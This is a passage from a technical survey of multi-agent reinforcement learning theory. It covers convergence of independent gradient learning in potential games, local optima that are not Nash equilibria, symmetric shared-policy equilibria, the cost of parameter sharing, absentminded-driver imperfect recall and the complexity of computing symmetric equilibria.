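The argument fails if d(s) is zero for some state, because the ratio can then be infinite. The theorems therefore assume state coverage, meaning that the team visits every state with positive probability whatever its policies. A starting distribution that includes every state guarantees this. Under this assumption, *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the joint policies at which gradient ascent stops are exactly the Nash equilibria. The proof does not need a common payoff, and *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) gives the same equivalence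 for general stochastic games. But without a potential function, agents that follow their own gradients may never reach a stopping point.

For a single agent, gradient domination means every stopping point is optimal. But in a team it limits only what one agent could gain while the others keep their policies fixed, so a stopping point can still be a poor equilibrium.

### Learning separately at the same time

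Leonardos and colleagues study agents that adjust their action probabilities directly. At each step, all agents simultaneously move their probabilities a little way along the gradient of their own payoffs, then project the results back onto valid probabilities. Each agent's gradient is its own part of the gradient of Φ, so together the agents perform ordinary gradient ascent on Φ. If the steps are small enough, the agents therefore don't cycle like two drivers who keep switching sides at the same moment. A step size of (1 − γ)³/(2nγA) is small enough for n agents with at most A actions each.

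An ε-equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. With exact gradients, the agents reach one within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², though the last joint policy may not be an ε-equilibrium. If the agents estimate gradients from sampled play, the bound rises to 1/ε⁶, and each agent must also play random actions occasionally to keep its estimates from becoming too noisy.

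Learning separately scales well with the size of the team. *Gradient play in stochastic games* compares a bound for separate learners, which is proportional to the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, with a bound for a central learner, which is proportional to their product. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is nearly ten million. But separate learners are guaranteed only an equilibrium, not the team optimum that a central learner is guaranteed.

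The bounds are far stricter than necessary in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested a potential-type game with eight agents, four locations and two states. The agents earn more in crowded locations, but if more than four choose the same one, all eight move to a state with much lower rewards, which they can leave only by spreading out two to a location. In all ten runs, the agents learned to avoid the bad state by splitting evenly between the two best locations. The step size was 0.0001, while the theorem requires about 0.00000001. With a step size of 0.001, the agents did not converge reliably.

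*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) keeps the 1/ε² rate but removes the explicit dependence on the number of states. It also proves a bound of 1/ε⁵ samples for agents that estimate values from a linear combination of features instead of a table with one entry per state.

### Where softmax gradients vanish

Most practical systems avoid the projection step by using softmax policies. In each state, every action a has a weight θₐ that can be any real number, and the agent plays a with probability exp(θₐ)/Σ_b exp(θ_b). The slope of the payoff in the weight for action a in state s is then

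∂Vᵢ/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · πᵢ(a | s) · Aᵢ(s, a)

The factor πᵢ(a | s) makes the slope zero for any action the agent never plays, however good that action would be. If the agent always plays an action, the slope is also zero, because the action has no advantage over what the agent already does. So the gradient is zero at every deterministic joint policy, whether or not the policy is an equilibrium.

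A softmax policy with finite weights is never deterministic, but agents can learn very slowly when their policies are nearly deterministic. Suppose driver 1 keeps left with probability 0.999 and driver 2 keeps right with probability 0.999. Driver 1 could raise the payoff from about 0.002 to 0.999 by always keeping right, but the slope of the payoff in each of driver 1's weights has a magnitude of only about 0.001.

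*On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) measures this danger with c, the smallest probability that any agent gives to its currently best actions in any state. For the two drivers, c is 0.001. An agent can gain at most a constant times the size of the gradient divided by c by changing its policy alone. A small gradient is therefore good evidence of a near-equilibrium only when c is not small. Where the gradient is exactly zero, c is 1 at an equilibrium and 0 anywhere else.

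The natural gradient corrects for how strongly each weight affects the agent's behaviour. This cancels the factors d(s) and πᵢ(a | s), so each step multiplies an action's probability by exp(ηAᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γ)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves that agents using this update converge to an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the agents start with positive probability on every action and take small steps, and that the update's fixed points are isolated, meaning that each joint policy where the update stops has no others arbitrarily close to it.

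The potential never falls during learning, so under these assumptions the policies converge to a fixed point. This point must be an equilibrium. If it were not, some action would have a positive advantage there but a probability that had shrunk to zero. Once the policies are close enough to the limit, that action's multiplier exceeds the rescaling factor at every step, so its probability grows and cannot shrink to zero.

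In an experiment by Fox and colleagues, four agents crossed a small network in which they earned less on crowded links. Ordinary gradient ascent took about 2,000 iterations to converge, and the natural gradient took about 50. With five or more agents, ordinary gradient ascent had not converged after 3,000 iterations, while the natural gradient took fewer than 100 even with eight.

The natural gradient can still stall. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a common-payoff table in which one agent has three actions and the other has two. The agents started from uniform policies and stayed near a point that was not an equilibrium from roughly iteration 100 to 400, with both c and the gradient close to zero. An action that was bad early in training may have become very unlikely by the time it is worth playing. If each step multiplies the action's odds by 1.1, raising them from one in a million to even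 takes about 145 steps.

Adding λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s) to each agent's objective prevents this, because the penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The added term also removes c from the bounds, but it keeps agents from playing only their best actions, so they end near an equilibrium rather than exactly at one.

*Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) improves the natural gradient's rate to 1/ε, the same order as a known rate for a single agent. The proof requires that the gap between the advantages of the best and second-best actions does not shrink to zero during learning. Some games do not meet this condition. In a randomly generated common-payoff game with three agents, Sun and colleagues found that the gap settled at a positive value and c rose towards 1.

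The table lists the main guarantees. All of them also require some form of state coverage.

| Source | Update | Gradients | Further conditions | Cost of an ε-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Gradient on probabilities | Exact | None | 1/ε² steps |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Gradient on probabilities | Sampled | Forced exploration | 1/ε⁶ steps |
| Ding and colleagues | Gradient on probabilities | Sampled | Linear value estimates | 1/ε⁵ samples |
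| Fox and colleagues | Natural gradient, softmax | Exact | Isolated fixed points | Converges, no rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary or natural gradient, softmax | Exact | Isolated stationary points | 1/ε² steps, more if c is small |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same, with the log penalty | Exact | None | 1/ε² steps |
| Sun and colleagues | Natural gradient, softmax | Exact | Isolated stationary points, lasting gap | 1/ε steps after an initial period |

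More recent work covers a wider range of games. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies games in which changes in the potential match each player's gains only to within an error α. For games with decoupled dynamics, *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) drops the assumption that every player sees the state.

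### Local optima that are not equilibria

An older result in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) seems to contradict all this. The paper studies agents that share a reward but each see only part of the state. Each agent's policy depends on its latest observation or on a small fixed memory. According to the paper's third theorem, some local optima are not Nash equilibria.

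Their first theorem is that separate gradient learning equals joint gradient learning. Because the agents randomise independently, the logarithm of a joint action's probability is a sum with one term per agent. Differentiating with respect to agent k's weights leaves only agent k's term. Since all agents also receive the same reward, agent k can compute its part of the joint update from that reward and its own observations and actions, without knowing what its teammates did. The agents only have to learn simultaneously.

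Peshkin and colleagues tried this in a small simulated football game, with two learners against one opponent on a grid of 30 cells. Each learner saw only the four neighbouring cells and who had the ball. The pair did considerably better than a central Q-learner (a method that learns the value of each action) given the same limited observations. They did much worse against two of the three types of opponent when they couldn't pass, so they had learned some teamwork. In informal tests against a defender and more than two attackers, the learners mostly rushed to their own goal and stayed there.

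The second theorem states that every strict equilibrium is a local optimum. The proof shows that the payoff falls when any one agent's weights change, and concludes from this that it falls in every direction. That step is invalid for some kinds of policy. Suppose the payoff is −x² − y² + 3xy and each agent controls one of the numbers. Starting from (0, 0), the payoff falls if either agent changes its number alone, but rises if both increase their numbers by the same amount. A finite game can produce this payoff if each agent acts twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that the theorem does hold when every agent sees the state and can choose any action probabilities in each state. It also notes that the theorem fails for continuous actions, where quadratic payoffs give simple counterexamples.

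In the proof of the third theorem, each agent has a single adjustable weight. With agent 2's weight fixed, the payoff as a function of agent 1's weight has two peaks, one higher than the other. If agent 1 is on the lower peak and agent 2 is at its best response, no small change to either weight raises the payoff, but agent 1 could raise it by jumping to the higher peak.

For example, suppose agent 1 twice chooses between a left and a right button, has no memory, and has a teammate with nothing to do. The team earns 1 for two left presses, 2 for two right presses and 0 for one of each. If agent 1 presses right with probability p each time, the expected payoff is (1 − p)² + 2p². This is 1 at p = 0, falls to about 0.98 at p = 0.01, and exceeds 1 only when p is above two thirds. Always pressing left is therefore a local optimum, although agent 1 alone could double the payoff by always pressing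 right.

In the payoff table for the same game, agent 1 chooses between complete plans. If it follows the plan "right twice" with probability 0.01 and "left twice" otherwise, the payoff rises to 1.01, so always pressing left is not a local optimum there. The memoryless agent cannot mix plans this way, because at the second press it would have to remember which plan it picked.

So the third theorem does not conflict with the results on payoff tables and Markov games, since those depend on each agent's own problem having no poor local optima while its teammates stay fixed. Limited memory can remove that property, and so can a neural network, because small changes to its weights can produce only certain changes in behaviour. Gradient learners with either limitation may stop at a point that is not even an equilibrium. When agents share one policy, small changes affect all of them at once and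 a separate theorem applies.

### A safe payoff of 5 or a risky 10

Peshkin and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a three-state game from Boutilier in which both agents see the state. In the first state, agent 1 alone chooses a safe branch, which always pays 5, or a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and the team earns 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Let p be the probability that agent 1 takes the risky branch, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the agents pick a there. Leaving out discounting, which scales all the outcomes equally, the expected payoff is

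V = 5(1 − p) + 10p(2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

The two best equilibria take the risky branch and always match, for a payoff of 10. The game also has a range of bad equilibria with p = 0, where agent 1 always plays safe. Agent 2 then cannot affect the payoff, so every q₂ is a best response. If agent 1 deviates to the risky branch, it does best to pick the action agent 2 is more likely to pick, which gives an expected payoff of 10|2q₂ − 1|. This exceeds the safe payoff of 5 only if q₂ is below 0.25 or above 0.75, so the safe branch is a best response whenever q₂ lies in [0.25, 0.75], whatever the value of q₁.

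Agents that adjust these probabilities directly can easily end up there. Suppose they start with p = 0.5 and q₁ = q₂ = 0.55 and take very small gradient steps. Matching becomes more likely, but p falls faster and reaches zero when q₁ and q₂ are only about 0.65. The agents then never visit the risky state, so they stop learning how to behave in it and keep earning 5.

The game also has local optima that are not equilibria, even though both agents see everything and can choose any probabilities. One is p = 0, q₁ = 0.5 and q₂ = 1. Agent 2 would always pick a, so agent 1 could earn 10 by taking the risky branch and also picking a, but this requires a large change to both p and q₁. Raising p slightly while q₁ stays at 0.5 lowers the payoff, and changing q₁ alone has no effect while p is zero.

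This is the failure of state coverage that makes the ratio in gradient domination infinite. Suppose instead that one game in ten starts in the risky state. A small increase in q₁ then raises the payoff directly, and the risky branch becomes worthwhile once q₁ passes 0.75. The only bad equilibrium left is the one with p = 0 and q₁ = q₂ = 0.5, which is a saddle point.

Peshkin and colleagues ran separate gradient learning on the original game with softmax policies, a learning rate of 0.003 and a discount factor of 0.99. The agents typically moved towards the safe branch at first but later changed course, and all ten runs ended with a payoff very close to the maximum of 10.

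The softmax encoding explains the difference because it never lets p reach zero, so agent 2 always has a slight reason to commit to one action. With exact gradients, p shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and so do the updates to q₁ and q₂. The sum of 1/t has no upper limit, so these updates eventually add up to a large change, and the risky branch becomes the better choice. The encoding therefore keeps the agents from stopping at a payoff of 5, although it also slows learning near deterministic policies. The general convergence theorems do not cover this game, because its bad equilibria are not isolated and the chance of visiting the risky state has no positive lower bound.

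## Teams in which all agents run the same policy

Many designers use parameter sharing, in which every agent runs the same network weights. The shared policy learns from all the agents' experience, and the search space is much smaller. Ten agents with five actions each have a total of 40 free probabilities if they choose separately, but only four if they share a policy. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Foerster and colleagues in which parameter sharing was crucial for learning the best communication protocol. Agents with the same weights can still behave differently because each one feeds its own observations into the network. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) describe parameter sharing as a constraint on the joint policy, θ₁ = θ₂ = … = θₙ, and point out that it requires all agents to have the same actions.

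The earlier argument that local optima in a payoff table are equilibria does not carry over to agents with shared weights. It relied on multilinearity, which means that an agent not playing a best response can gain by shifting a little of its own probability to a better action. An agent with shared weights cannot make that shift alone. Emmons and colleagues nevertheless prove that, in a finite common-payoff game with interchangeable agents, if no small change to the shared weights improves the team's payoff, then no single agent can improve it by abandoning the shared policy.

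### Interchangeable agents

Two self-driving taxis serve a town where one group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. Each taxi chooses one trip. The payoff is 2 if they choose different trips and 1 if they choose the same one.

| | Taxi 2 drives home | Taxi 2 drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi 1 drives home** | 1 | 2 |
| **Taxi 1 drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

Swapping the taxis' actions does not change the payoff. In general, a permutation ρ of the agents is a symmetry of a common-payoff game if u(a₁, …, aₙ) = u(a_ρ(1), …, a_ρ(n)) for every joint action. In a variant of the game, taxi 1 has a permit only for the business district and taxi 2 only for the residential area. The payoff is 2 if each goes where its permit allows, 0 if each goes to the other place, and 1 if both go to the same place. Swapping the taxis' actions now turns a payoff of 2 into 0, so the identity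 permutation is the only symmetry.

An agent's orbit is the set of agents whose places it can take under some symmetry. A joint policy is symmetric if all agents in the same orbit use the same policy. For example, a team of three identical drones and two identical trucks can have a symmetric joint policy with one policy for the drones and another for the trucks.

A designer can also choose to respect only some of the symmetries. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square. Each is next to a group of guests and carries either food or drink. Guests can reach every robot except the one at the opposite corner. A group contributes 0 to the team's payoff if it can reach no drink, 1 if it can reach only drink, and 2 if it can reach both. If all four robots must share a policy, the best policy carries drink with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59,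 for an expected total of 6.63. If only robots at opposite corners must share a policy, one pair can carry food and the other drink, for a total of 8.

The butlers game is fully symmetric, although Emmons and colleagues present it as having only rotational symmetry. Any two of the four robots can trade places, because each group of guests reaches all the robots but one and the total depends only on how many carry drink. A ring of five robots, where guests reach only their own robot and its two neighbours, has rotational symmetry without full symmetry. Rotations can move any robot to any other's position, but swapping two neighbours can change the total.

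### Policies chosen before roles are assigned

Few real teams are perfectly symmetric, but many become symmetric if the designer must choose the policies before knowing who will do what. Suppose a game has two different roles, A and B, and a fair coin decides which agent gets which. Each agent's policy is a plan for both roles. If agent 1 uses plan f and agent 2 uses plan g, their expected payoff is

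½u(f(A), g(B)) + ½u(g(A), f(B))

Swapping f and g only swaps the two terms, so the game of choosing plans is symmetric no matter how different the roles are. Emmons and colleagues call this situation the veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls. It arises when a manufacturer programs household robots before selling them, or when a legislature writes laws that apply to everyone.

Identical taxis need only have the same probability distribution over starting positions, even if the town is not symmetric. Taxis of different types also qualify if each is equally likely to be given any type and position.

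Random roles can even help a team with a shared policy. Suppose a coin flip decides which taxi gets the business permit and which gets the residential one. Both taxis can then run the same policy, "drive where your permit allows", which always earns 2 because they hold different permits and so drive to different areas.

### Why a shared local optimum is an equilibrium

Without permits, nothing distinguishes the taxis. If both drive to work with probability p, they choose different trips with probability 2p(1 − p), so their expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). The maximum is 1.5, at p = 0.5. Neither taxi can raise this payoff by changing its policy alone, because if the other tosses a fair coin, their trips will differ half the time whatever the first taxi does.

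The theorem covers every case of this kind. Take any finite common-payoff game and any set of its symmetries. A symmetric joint policy that no small symmetric change improves is a Nash equilibrium, even against large changes by one agent. The proof starts from a symmetric joint policy π that is not an equilibrium and finds a better one arbitrarily close to it:

1. Since π is not an equilibrium, some agent could raise the payoff by g > 0 by always playing some action b. Let k be the number of agents in its orbit.
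2. Every agent in the orbit now plays b with a small probability t and otherwise follows its old policy. The new joint policy is symmetric and close to π.
3. The chance that exactly one agent switches to b is kt(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹. The chance that two or more switch is at most k(k − 1)t²/2.
4. If exactly one agent switches, the expected payoff rises by g, whichever agent it is. This is where the proof uses symmetry: some permutation moves that agent into the first agent's place without changing π or the payoff.
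5. If two or more agents switch, the payoff may fall, but by no more than D, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

The total change is therefore at least kt(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹g − k(k − 1)t²D/2. The first term shrinks in proportion to t and the second in proportion to t², so the change is positive when t is small enough. With ten agents and t = 0.001, a single switch is about 220 times as likely as two or more.

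Suppose each taxi independently drives to work with probability 0.2, for an expected payoff of 1.32. If one taxi always drove to work and the other kept its policy, the payoff would rise by 0.48 to 1.8. If instead each taxi independently switched to always driving to work with probability t = 0.01, and otherwise kept its policy, the payoff would rise by about 0.0095. This is slightly less than 2 × 0.01 × 0.48 = 0.0096 because both taxis occasionally switch at once.

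A team that has reached such an optimum can improve only if at least two agents change their policies. The result also extends to several teams with conflicting goals. If each team is at a symmetric local optimum given what the other teams do, no agent on any team can gain by deviating alone.

A shared policy can be an equilibrium without being the best one. If the two drivers from the traffic example each independently keep left with probability p, their expected payoff is p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 0.5, so tossing a coin is the worst policy they could share, but it is still an equilibrium.

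A gradient learner that starts exactly at a minimum or saddle point stays there, but these points are equilibria too. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, give the argument for two agents, extending an earlier result to approximate equilibria. Let x be the shared policy, written as a list of probabilities, and A the symmetric payoff table. The payoff is xᵀAx and its gradient is 2Ax. Entry a of Ax is one agent's expected payoff from playing action a against a partner who follows x. The shared gradient is therefore twice the gradient for one agent changing its policy alone, so learning stops exactly where neither agent can gain from such a change.

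### Improvements that take two agents

The payoff of 1.5 is a maximum only if both taxis must use the same probability. Neither taxi can improve on it by changing its own probability alone, but the two can if they change theirs in opposite directions. If taxi 1 drives to work with probability 0.5 + d and taxi 2 with probability 0.5 − d, the payoff is 1.5 + 2d². After any such shift, each taxi can raise the payoff by going further in its own direction, and the pair ends up at 2.

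Whether a shared optimum has this weakness depends on whether it randomises. Emmons and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, in a non-degenerate game, a symmetric local optimum is also a local optimum among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic. A game is degenerate if it has a deterministic equilibrium where two or more agents could each switch actions without lowering the payoff, or a mixed equilibrium where the randomising makes no difference to the payoff.

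In the deterministic case, at most one agent can switch without lowering the shared payoff. Any small change that involves two agents therefore loses more than they gain by shifting together, as at a strict equilibrium.

In the mixed case, the argument uses the smallest group of agents that can change the expected payoff by committing to actions they already sometimes play. The group must have at least two members, because at an equilibrium all the actions a single agent uses earn the same expected payoff. In the taxi example, two are enough. If every member of the group shifts a small probability t towards a suitable action, the expected payoff stays the same unless all of them switch at once, in which case it rises. For a group of m agents, the gain is proportional to tᵐ, so it is always positive but may be tiny.

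The exclusion of degenerate games is necessary. Suppose two agents earn 1 whenever either of them plays a, 1 + ε if one plays b and the other c, and −10 if both play b or both play c. Their best shared policy is deterministic: both play a. But either agent can switch from a without lowering the payoff as long as the other plays a, so if one shifts probability t to b and the other shifts t to c, their expected payoff rises by εt².

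The best shared policy can also be stable without being the best the team could do. Ten robots earn 1 if all of them play a, 1 + ε if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, and 0 otherwise. They could earn the larger reward every time if one were assigned b and the rest c, but robots that share a policy have to randomise. Their best chance is for each to play b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, which succeeds only 39 per cent of the time. Unless ε exceeds about 1.58, they do better if they all play a. That is a strict equilibrium, so small changes to their policies don't improve the expected reward, even if all ten robots change at once.

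### How often the best shared policy is unstable

To estimate how common unstable optima are, Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric common-payoff games with GAMUT, a standard suite of game generators. For the random games, they drew every payoff uniformly between −100 and 100, with the same payoff for joint actions that differ only in which agent takes which action. For the coordination games, they drew payoffs between 0 and 100 when all agents choose the same action and between −100 and 0 otherwise. They sampled 100 games for each combination of two to five agents and two to five actions.

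Finding the best symmetric policy exactly is NP-hard, so the experiments used 20 searches per game, each from a random starting point. Ten used a standard method for constrained optimisation, and ten used the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology in which the share s(a) of action a grows at the rate s(a)[U(a) − U], where U(a) is the payoff of playing a against the current population and U is the average payoff. The best of the 20 results was treated as the optimum.

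| Class of games | Players and actions | Best shared policy is mixed | One replicator run finds it | At least one of ten finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 and 2 | 36% | 93% | 100% |
| Random | 5 and 5 | 47% | 30% | 87% |
| Coordination | 2 and 2 | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Coordination | 5 and 5 | 0% | 24% | 90% |

Across all sizes, the best shared policy was mixed in 36 to 60 per cent of random games. These games are non-degenerate with probability one, so every mixed optimum is unstable. With two players and two actions, the best shared policy is mixed exactly when choosing different actions gives a higher payoff than matching on either action. The three payoffs are independent and equally likely to be the largest, so this should happen in a third of games, which is close to the 36 per cent observed at this size. In coordination games, the best shared policy is always stable because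 agents get the highest payoff when they all choose the same action.

A single run of either method found the best known policy 24 to 93 per cent of the time. The best of ten runs found it at least 87 per cent of the time, so restarting the search is worthwhile.

### When payoffs or policies are slightly off

In practice, payoffs may not be exactly equal and training may stop short of an optimum. Emmons and colleagues give a bound for each case. In the first case, if every agent's payoff is within ε of the common payoff for every joint action, a symmetric local optimum of the common-payoff game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the actual game. This is because no agent gains by deviating from the optimum in the common-payoff game, and the difference in payoff between any two of an agent's actions changes by at most 2ε in the actual game.

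For approximate policies, the bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two joint policies assign to any set of outcomes. A joint policy within distance δ of a symmetric local optimum is an equilibrium to within 4δM, where M is the largest absolute payoff. For the taxis, M is 2, so a distance of 0.01 guarantees that neither can gain more than 0.08. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change incentives, so we can subtract 1.5 from each, which reduces M to 0.5 and the bound to 0.02.

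Both bounds limit what one agent can gain, but not what the team can lose when several agents react at once. Suppose each taxi gets a tiny private bonus for driving to work. Tossing coins is still almost an equilibrium, but each taxi's best response is now to drive to work. If both do so, their common payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues tested this on the random games with unstable optima, using the worst possible infinitesimal change to the payoffs. When all the agents switched to their new best responses at once, the original payoff fell by 56 to 90 per cent on average, depending on the size of the game.

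### What a shared policy costs

How much a team loses by sharing a policy varies greatly between games. In one game from Emmons and colleagues, where the loss is small, two robots find a resource that only one can use. Each acts either cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. Each robot's need is private and equally likely to be high or low. The team earns 6 if a robot with high need gets the resource and 4 if one with low need does.

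The best shared policy is to be cautious when need is low and to be aggressive with some probability p when need is high. The expected payoff has three parts:

- Both needs are low a quarter of the time, and the payoff is 4.
- One need is high and the other low half the time. The payoff is 6 with probability p and averages 5 otherwise, for an expected value of 5 + p.
- Both needs are high a quarter of the time. The payoff is 6 unless both robots are aggressive, for an expected value of 6(1 − p²).

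The total is 5 + p/2 − 3p²/2, which reaches its maximum of 121/24, or about 5.04, at p = 1/6. Emmons and colleagues give 77/18, or about 4.28. Their calculation uses a payoff of 4 whenever both robots are cautious, but the average is 5 when one of them has high need and the payoff is 6 when both do. The optimal value cannot be 4.28, since robots that are always cautious earn 5.

The policy is correct and is an equilibrium. For a robot with high need, the expected team payoff is 5.5 from either action. For one with low need, it is about 4.58 from caution and 3.67 from aggression. If the robots could use different policies, robot 1 could be aggressive whenever its need is high while robot 2 is always cautious. The team payoff would then be 5.25, and the shared policy's payoff is about 4 per cent lower.

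Kuba and colleagues construct a game in which sharing a policy can lose almost all of the payoff. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. Agents with different policies can earn 1 every time. If each agent independently chooses 0 with the same probability θ, the expected payoff is 2θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ². This is highest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 2/2ⁿ, which is one half for two agents and about 0.002 for ten.

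All the agents in this game belong to one orbit, because agents can trade places within each half and the two halves can trade places as a whole. The theorem of Emmons and colleagues therefore guarantees that tossing fair coins is an equilibrium, although it almost never succeeds. Coin tossing does so badly because the payoff depends on which agents choose 0, not just on how many do. If the team earned 1 for any even split, ten coin-tossing agents would succeed about 25 per cent of the time.

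Kuba and colleagues also compared algorithms on simulated robots in which separate agents control the limbs. On every task, their algorithms, which give each agent its own weights, beat two that share weights across agents. One of their algorithms won by more as the number of agents grew. Their algorithms also update the agents one at a time to keep the updates from interfering with each other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights.

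Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) ask which rewards make differences between agents worthwhile in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. If spreading the same effort more evenly among agents never lowers a task's score, a team of identical agents can do as well as any other. If instead concentrating effort in fewer agents always raises a task's score, and a higher score on any task raises the reward, specialists do strictly better unless the best identical team puts all its effort into one task.

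For example, suppose each task's score is the highest effort any agent puts into it, and the reward is the lowest score. With M tasks, identical agents each put 1/M of their effort into every task and earn 1/M, while M or more specialists covering every task earn 1. The gap can narrow if identical agents randomise independently, which this analysis excludes. Two taxis that must both make the same trip earn 1, while two that each toss a coin to choose a trip earn 1.5 on average.

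A team can often avoid the loss without giving up shared weights. Amir and colleagues found in simulations that the advantage of separate policies disappeared as the agents' observations became richer, because a shared network can then distinguish agents by their observations. The most direct method is to include each agent's number in the network's input. In the game from Kuba and colleagues, the shared policy "choose 0 if your number is at most n/2, otherwise 1" earns 1 every time. Other methods share only some layers of the network or give each agent its own subset of the weights.

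### Agents that forget

The theorem about symmetric local optima concerns mixed policies in a payoff table, where an agent randomises once over complete plans. Learning agents usually use behavioural policies, which randomise separately at each decision. The two are equivalent only for an agent with perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it has observed or done. Emmons and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that forgets.

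The standard example is the absentminded driver of Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. His payoff is 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second and 1 if he continues past both. He must continue with the same probability p at both exits, so his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

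The driver faces the same problem as a team with a shared policy. Suppose two agents each make the decision at one exit, and a coin decides who gets which. If they continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff is 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂. When one agent uses 2/3, the other cannot affect the payoff, so the driver's optimum of 2/3 is an equilibrium of the team. Two agents with different policies could earn 2 if one always continued and the other always left. The driver cannot earn this because the same probability applies at both exits, just as identical taxis cannot agree on who drives home because they run the same policy.

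*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) calls this way of treating a forgetful player the multiselves approach. Conversely, *Imperfect-Recall Games* by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counts team games with limited communication as examples of imperfect recall, because a team treated as one player "forgets" at one member's turn what another member knows.

A forgetful player who follows causal decision theory judges a deviation as a change to the current action only, and assumes that they will act as before whenever the same situation recurs. A player who follows evidential decision theory assumes that the change will apply every time. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a policy is an equilibrium in the causal sense exactly when it is a stationary point of the expected payoff, meaning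 that no small change to the policy raises the payoff to first order. They assume that the player judges how likely each position is by how often the policy reaches it. At p = 2/3, the absentminded driver thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he is at the first exit, and expects a payoff of 1.6 whether he leaves or continues. Every optimal policy is also an equilibrium in the evidential sense, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither converse holds.

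This distinction explains the earlier example of a memoryless agent that presses a button twice and earns 1 for two left presses, 2 for two right presses and 0 for one of each. Always pressing left is a local optimum. It is an equilibrium in the causal sense, because changing one press lowers the payoff to 0, but not in the evidential sense, because changing both raises it to 2. If several such agents share a policy, a local optimum ensures that no single decision can be improved, but an agent might still do better by switching to another policy, so the local optimum need not be a Nash equilibrium.

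Continuous actions cause another problem. The proof requires that each agent can move a small probability onto one particular action. A Gaussian policy, which draws an action from a bell curve, can move or widen the curve but cannot add a small chance of one distant action. The agents may therefore stop at a local optimum even when one of them could improve the team's payoff by making a large change to its policy. Agents with limited memory can get stuck in the same way.

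### The difficulty of finding a symmetric equilibrium

Scanning a payoff table for its largest entry quickly finds a team optimum, but that entry often requires the agents to play different actions. Finding the best policy they can all share is much harder. Suppose two agents each name a point in a network and earn 1 if the two points are different and directly connected. With different policies, they can earn 1 by naming the two ends of any connection. In 1965 Motzkin and Straus proved that the best shared policy earns 1 − 1/w on average, where w is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other. Finding w is NP-hard, so finding the best shared policy is too.

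Merely finding some symmetric equilibrium is easier, but probably still hard in general. Ghosh and Hollender prove that this problem is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search), even with two players. CLS contains the problems that can be reduced to finding a point where gradient descent stops. A CLS-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time.

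The hardness applies only when the required precision is extreme. Ghosh and Hollender note that gradient descent finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table and in 1/ε, so a designer who needs three correct decimals is much better off than one who needs a hundred.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, show that the problem stays in CLS with any number of players, and also when symmetries can relabel actions, which matters for agents trained separately. They conclude that gradient methods are essentially the best general approach, short of a breakthrough in complexity theory. Games with many symmetries are an exception. If all the agents are interchangeable and have a small, fixed number of actions, they can find a symmetric equilibrium to high precision in time polynomial in the size of the table.

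Finding an equilibrium can be just as hard in games that do not require symmetry if the team faces an adversary. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends the two-player problem with an adversary who can win a large payoff whenever the two teammates' policies differ noticeably. The teammates therefore play almost the same policy at any equilibrium, and finding an approximate equilibrium of this three-player game is also CLS-complete.

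Even without an opponent or a symmetry requirement, finding an equilibrium can be hard when the payoff table is too large to write out. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) study agents with two actions each who play a separate common-payoff game with every neighbour in a network and add up the payoffs. They prove that finding an exact equilibrium, pure or mixed, is CLS-complete. Finding an exact causal equilibrium is therefore equally hard for a forgetful decision-maker, even one who never faces the same decision twice in a game and always has two actions.

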